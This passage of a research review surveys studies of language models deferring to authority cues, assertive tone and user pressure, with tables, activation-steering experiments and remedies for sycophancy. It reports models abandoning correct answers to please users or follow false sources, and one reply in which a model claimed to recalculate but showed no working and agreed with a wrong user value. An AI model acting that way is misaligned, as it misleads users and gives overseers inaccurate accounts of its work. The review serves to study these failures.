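| Another participant | 5.9 | 14.0 | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Professor | 9.7 | 29.7 | 55.1 | 84.9 |
| Session organiser | 9.6 | 33.0 | 51.0 | 87.0 |

Attributing a note to an authority instead of a fellow participant raised the error rate by an average of about 10 points when the note was bare and about 25 when it included an argument. An assertive tone raised it by 16 and 27 points, respectively. The two authorities differed by less than two points on average. That is a little surprising, because an organiser need not know the subject, though one might plausibly have the answer key.

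A professor's name had a larger effect when the note was assertive, which the averages don't show. It added about 4 points to a hedged bare note but 16 to an assertive one. When the note included a false argument, the name added 19 points if the note was hedged and 34 if it was assertive. Hedging didn't fully prevent errors, as a false argument from an unsure participant still produced an error rate of 36%. This matches the 2024 finding that advice described as doubtful still has some influence.

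Ni repeated the test of bare notes with an independently written prompt. Both effects were in the same direction as before but smaller. The model often failed to finish its answer when the organiser was assertive. After Ni accounted for the unfinished answers, only the effect of tone was reliable.

### Do the cues share an internal signal?

A result for one cue is more likely to hold for another if both work through the same process inside a model. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) looked for such a process in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models statements that contradicted facts the models had learned, such as "The grass is definitely purple" or "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Qwen2.5-7B followed the false statement 90% of the time with the stronger wording and 14% with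 the weaker wording.

The researchers then measured the average difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt) between strong and weak versions of prompts in which the statement was true. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations on weakly worded false statements raised the rate of following from 14% to 76%. Differences measured with one kind of cue (wording, source credibility, cited evidence or consensus) also worked on others, which suggests that the four cues act at least partly through a shared signal. When the researchers swapped only this component of the activations between matched prompts, they reproduced 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo.

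First-person confidence was the exception, since changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour by only about 0.01. Ni, by contrast, found a large effect of tone in the newer and bigger Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3-32B looks more like the older model, as it ignored the stated reliability of a source. The two results on tone could differ because of the model or the wording, since Ni's hedge ("probably B") also weakened the statement itself. No study has tested the same sentences on several generations of Qwen.

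The shared signal doesn't carry over well to new subjects. Shih and colleagues found that a component measured on questions about colours closed 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, while one measured on the materials questions closed 57%.

Mammen and colleagues measured how a model's activations differ between answers written in the style of an expert and of a beginner, with no labels attached. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the model less likely to follow a wrong answer labeled as a physician's. If expert style and expert labels share a signal in the activations, the professor persona's label and prose in the 2024 test probably influenced the judge in the same direction.

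Joswin and colleagues found that the changes a hint causes inside the model have less in common across questions. When they took the change that a physician's hint caused on one question and added it to the same question without the hint, 63% to 82% of answers flipped. Adding the average change over all questions flipped at most 7%. However, they altered only one layer of the model, and Shih and colleagues found that swapping one layer had a smaller effect than swapping eight.

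### Which effects are reliable?

Quoting an expert is the most reliable authority cue. It increased following in all four models that Ravikiran and Vohra tested and on average across the 14 that Seo and colleagues tested. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found that every open-weight model they tested followed the same wrong answer more often when it came from a "verified source" than when the note was hedged. The size of the effect varies widely by model, from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 66% for Gemma. Finer distinctions of rank influence models much less reliably, and a user's claim to be an expert has had little effect on plain factual questions.

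An assertive tone also usually makes a model follow an explanation more closely, but this effect varies more between models, and some barely respond to an explicit statement of reliability. The effect of "we think" depends mainly on how the user words the question that follows.

Question difficulty matters for every kind of source. Averaged over four named sources, Ravikiran and Vohra's models abandoned 6.6% of their correct answers on English questions when the other three models had all answered correctly, and 27.8% when the other three had all missed. Changing the surrounding text can also weaken a strong cue. When Shih and colleagues added redundant statements to questions about countries and US states, the effect of authority fell from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states. Irrelevant padding weakened it similarly.

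These results make it hard to generalise from the "small" effect found in 2024. Newer models less often follow a bare suggestion from a fellow participant or a student, so attributing the suggestion to an expert can raise the rate at which they follow it by more. For several of them, the increase is large.

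## Is this sycophancy, and can it be reduced without blocking good advice?

Anagnostidis and Bulian interpret their high influence scores as confirming earlier reports of sycophancy. They compare the effect to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its handler's face to know when to stop tapping its hoof. They suggest that the mechanism is anchoring, in which the first opinion a judge sees influences its answer too much, but their experiment did not test this.

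A sycophantic model agrees with the user, so it should follow a user's view more than the same view from anyone else. An anchored model would move toward an answer because it had seen it, whoever gave it. In the 2024 prompts, the advice came from a third party, whom the judge had no obvious reason to please. The strong effect of quoting an expert counts against anchoring as a full explanation. So does the GSM8K test, where the judge saw a random number recommended with and without an explanation, and picked it far less often with one.

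It is also possible that models treat any asserted answer as evidence and give it too much weight.

### A verified source against a user

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra tested whether following a source is the same behaviour as agreeing with a user. Eight models answered trivia questions in their own words, and the test compared two notes that gave the same wrong answer. One read "According to the verified source, the answer is X", and the other read "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is X".

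The source note flipped 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of the eight models, but only 0.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the share of wrong answers for five of the eight models.

| Model | Verified source | User |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
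| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the user's claim, so agreement with users can't explain why they followed the source. The gap between the source's effect and the user's was smaller in the other three models. The user's claim had 85% of the source's effect in Qwen3.5-27B and 75% in OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

The two notes differ in wording as well as speaker, though. "Verified" implies that someone checked the answer, while "pretty sure" expresses some doubt. Part of the gap may therefore be a reasonable response to stronger evidence.

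### Separating the two inside a model

Kumar and Chopra also looked for the difference in the models' activations, internal numbers that can be pictured as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. They averaged these points over prompts with the source note, and again over the same prompts without it. The arrow from one average to the other is the "source direction". They found a "user direction" in the same way.

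To remove a direction *v*, scaled to length 1, from the activations *h*, they calculated

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

The term *h·v* measures how far the point lies along the arrow. Subtracting the part along the arrow leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged, just as removing a traveller's northward movement leaves the eastward movement unchanged. The model then continues from the altered numbers. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often three models followed wrong answers.

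| Model | Direction removed | Following the source | Following the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing each direction mainly affected the matching note. The pattern was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

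Results from two other models don't support the separation. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona cut source-following by 70.1 points, compared with 65.9 for removing the source direction, so the test couldn't isolate a response to sources. Gemma-4 often followed the source note, but no tested direction reliably controlled this.

Even where the separation worked, the source and user directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means identical). Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder represents who endorsed it.

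### Sycophancy as overweighted evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy is one case of a model's general tendency to revise its answers based on the prompt's contents. In their tests of four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, a credible source was more persuasive than the user, who was more persuasive than a neutral third party. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

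They also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. A model trying to please the user should have agreed less when only the grader would see its answer. However, both prompts also stated that the score depended only on accuracy, which may have weakened any motive to please.

In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 weights out of billions and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also followed reliable sources less often, even when the source was correcting a mistake. Repeating the selection with fresh sycophancy examples picked 70% to 85% of the same weights, while using examples of source-following alone picked about a third, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights.

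Evidence about training also weakens the idea that models follow advice mainly to please people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end. Researchers often blame sycophancy on this stage, in which developers reward the replies that people like, but it raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the benchmark where a user disputes a correct answer, all three models gave in most often after pre-training, before they had learned to follow instructions. Those scores are less certain because models at that stage hold conversations poorly.

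The 2024 effect therefore overlaps with sycophancy but is broader. The judges seem to give too much weight to asserted answers in general, and sycophancy is the case where the answer is the user's. Anchoring may still explain part of the effect, since judges also moved toward advice that the prompt described as doubtful.

### Warnings, examples and fine-tuning

Anagnostidis and Bulian tried to reduce influence with prompts alone. They added warnings that ranged from telling the judge to be critical of explanations to telling it to ignore them completely. They also made the judge begin its reply by disregarding the opinions it had seen. They call this chain-of-thought prompting, though the term usually means asking for step-by-step reasoning. They also showed the judge five worked examples in which it answered correctly regardless of what the advocate recommended.

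The table gives influence scores for explained advice, followed by those for bare answers.

| Prompt | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.865 / 0.938 | 0.885 / 0.922 | 0.845 / 0.797 |
| Told to ignore advice | 0.897 / 0.835 | 0.870 / 0.787 | 0.863 / 0.772 |
| Five worked examples | 0.959 / 0.962 | 0.856 / 0.815 | 0.726 / 0.800 |
| Mild warning and disregarding opening | 0.760 / 0.623 | 0.725 / 0.780 | 0.818 / 0.782 |
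| Told to ignore advice and disregarding opening | 0.860 / 0.760 | 0.870 / 0.833 | 0.800 / 0.820 |

Telling Llama 2 to ignore explanations made it follow them slightly more. The worked examples also raised its score, perhaps because the judge's correct reply in them agreed with the advocate whenever the advocate was right. The same examples lowered Falcon's score for explained advice. A mild warning combined with the disregarding opening worked best for Llama 2. But the lowest score for any model and prompt was 0.613, while a judge that ignored all advice would score about 0.3 on these datasets.

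The score also can't show whether a remedy is good. A judge that accepted every correct recommendation and rejected every wrong one would get the same score as one that ignored all advice, although only the first would benefit from the advice.

Fine-tuning was more effective. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b on CommonsenseQA conversations, and it learned to ignore explanations. They measured this with explanations for wrong answers, so it is unclear how the training affected the model's use of good ones. They also warn that fine-tuning can weaken instruction-following or safety, but they did not test for either.

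Kumar and Chopra tried to remove deference to authority without retraining. They combined the effects of right and wrong source notes into one "authority direction" and removed it. On trivia, this cut the rate at which Qwen3.5 followed wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%. The rate fell by 16 to 30 points in GPT-OSS and the two OLMo models but stayed above 40%, and it barely changed in Gemma-4 (58.7% to 55.8%). A standard method for steering models away from sycophancy lowered source-following by only 3 to 17 points in the three models they tried it on. They detected no loss of accuracy on two general benchmarks, but the tests were too small to rule out losses of 6 to 14 points. They did not check whether the models could still learn from a correct source.

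### Showing the competing arguments

A judge might do better if it could compare arguments. When Anagnostidis and Bulian gave judges explanations for several options at once, the judges became better at telling correct explanations from incorrect ones. Their accuracy recovered only partly, though, and was still lower than with no advice.

Kim and Khashabi had more success when they showed each model its own earlier answer alongside a challenger's and asked which was more accurate. Models adopted the challenger's answer in 43.6% of cases, compared with 56.1% when the same reasoning came in a user's follow-up.

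| Setting | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's follow-up | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 points |
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 points |

(The side-by-side percentages average the scores of the eight models. Rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the first row.)

The comparison prevented more bad changes than good ones, but the net gain was only 3.5 points, and models missed about 11 points of corrections. GPT-4o mini instead adopted the challenger's answer more often in the side-by-side setting (46.1% against 37.6%).

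### What resistance costs

Ni directly measured what Qwen3.5-27B loses by resisting advice, using questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. In some cases, Ni showed the model its own earlier reasoning and answer before giving the advice.

| Outcome | Advice | Earlier reasoning hidden | Earlier reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost | Bare wrong answer | 27.6% | 1.9% |
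| Right answers lost | With a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected | Bare correct answer | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected | With a true explanation | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Part of the drop in corrections was unrelated to the advice. When Ni repeated the question without advice, the model fixed 21.4% of its wrong answers if its earlier reasoning was hidden, but only 8.5% if it was visible. After adjusting for this difference, showing the earlier reasoning still lowered the correction rate by 40 percentage points for notes without an explanation. The drop for notes with a true explanation was no longer reliable.

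The model's resistance doesn't seem to come from favoring its own work. The model kept right answers about as often when Ni presented the same text as another participant's solution.

The value of this protection depends on how often the advice is right. With bare notes, it saved 25.7 points of right answers but lost 56.9 points of corrections, so it would improve accuracy only if wrong advice about right answers were at least 2.2 times as common as right advice about wrong answers. With arguments attached, the break-even ratio falls to 1.2.

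Other ways of making models resistant have a similar drawback. Hussain and Nielbo compared six methods on three datasets, measuring how well models resisted wrong peers and how readily they accepted correct ones. Across all the methods, greater resistance to wrong peers came with less acceptance of correct ones. This was true even of an instruction the researchers had written specifically to avoid the trade-off.

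The same link appears between models. Shapira and colleagues mixed questions where the suggested answer was right with questions where it was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 would score better on a benchmark that tested only resistance to users, but the score would not show how rarely it accepted help. System prompts that warned only about users also made models follow reliable sources less often.

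Training can sometimes avoid the trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to keep right answers under unsupported pressure, to correct wrong answers when given evidence, or to do both. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure lowered the rate at which it gave in by 32.9 points, but also lowered its correction rate by about 50 points. On questions about lesser-known people and things, training the same model for both goals lowered the rate at which it gave in by 46.9 points and raised its correction rate by at least 13.5 points. Joint training still left a trade-off on one to three of the four datasets, depending on the model.

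These successes don't necessarily contradict the frontier that Hussain and Nielbo found. Ma and colleagues paired good corrections with evidence and bad ones with mere insistence, so a model could learn to distinguish them. Scripted peers who only state an answer offer no such clue, so the model has to work out for itself whether they are right.

### Models that check the answer

The flip rate, the share of answers that change under pressure, doesn't distinguish between a model correcting a mistake and giving in to the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the two using arithmetic problems with known answers. They replayed a model's answer followed by a user's objection or contrary opinion, and compared the result with that of an otherwise identical conversation without the user's remark.

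Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when challenged. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% without pressure to between 70% and 91% under four of the six civil remarks, and between 85% and 94% of those replies reached the correct side. A user's fairly confident contrary opinion led it to abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51.1 points.

Under the same remark, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. When it showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. A remedy that made both models stick to their answers would help Haiku 4.5 keep correct ones, but it could stop Sonnet 4.6 from fixing its mistakes.

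Huang and Zhang also gave Sonnet 4.6 complete calculations as its earlier answer, some with an inserted error. Under two kinds of objection, the model corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. It still corrected faulty calculations less often than wrong answers given without a calculation. It was also uncertain whether sound calculations were protected from objections on fresh problems, and the whole arithmetic test used one type of problem.

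Hussain and Nielbo found that models conformed most when they had no independent way to check an answer. They recommend giving models a way to check instead of another instruction to stand firm. But the opportunity to check isn't enough. In one reply, Haiku 4.5 wrote that it was recalculating, but it showed no working and gave a new wrong value that agreed with the user.
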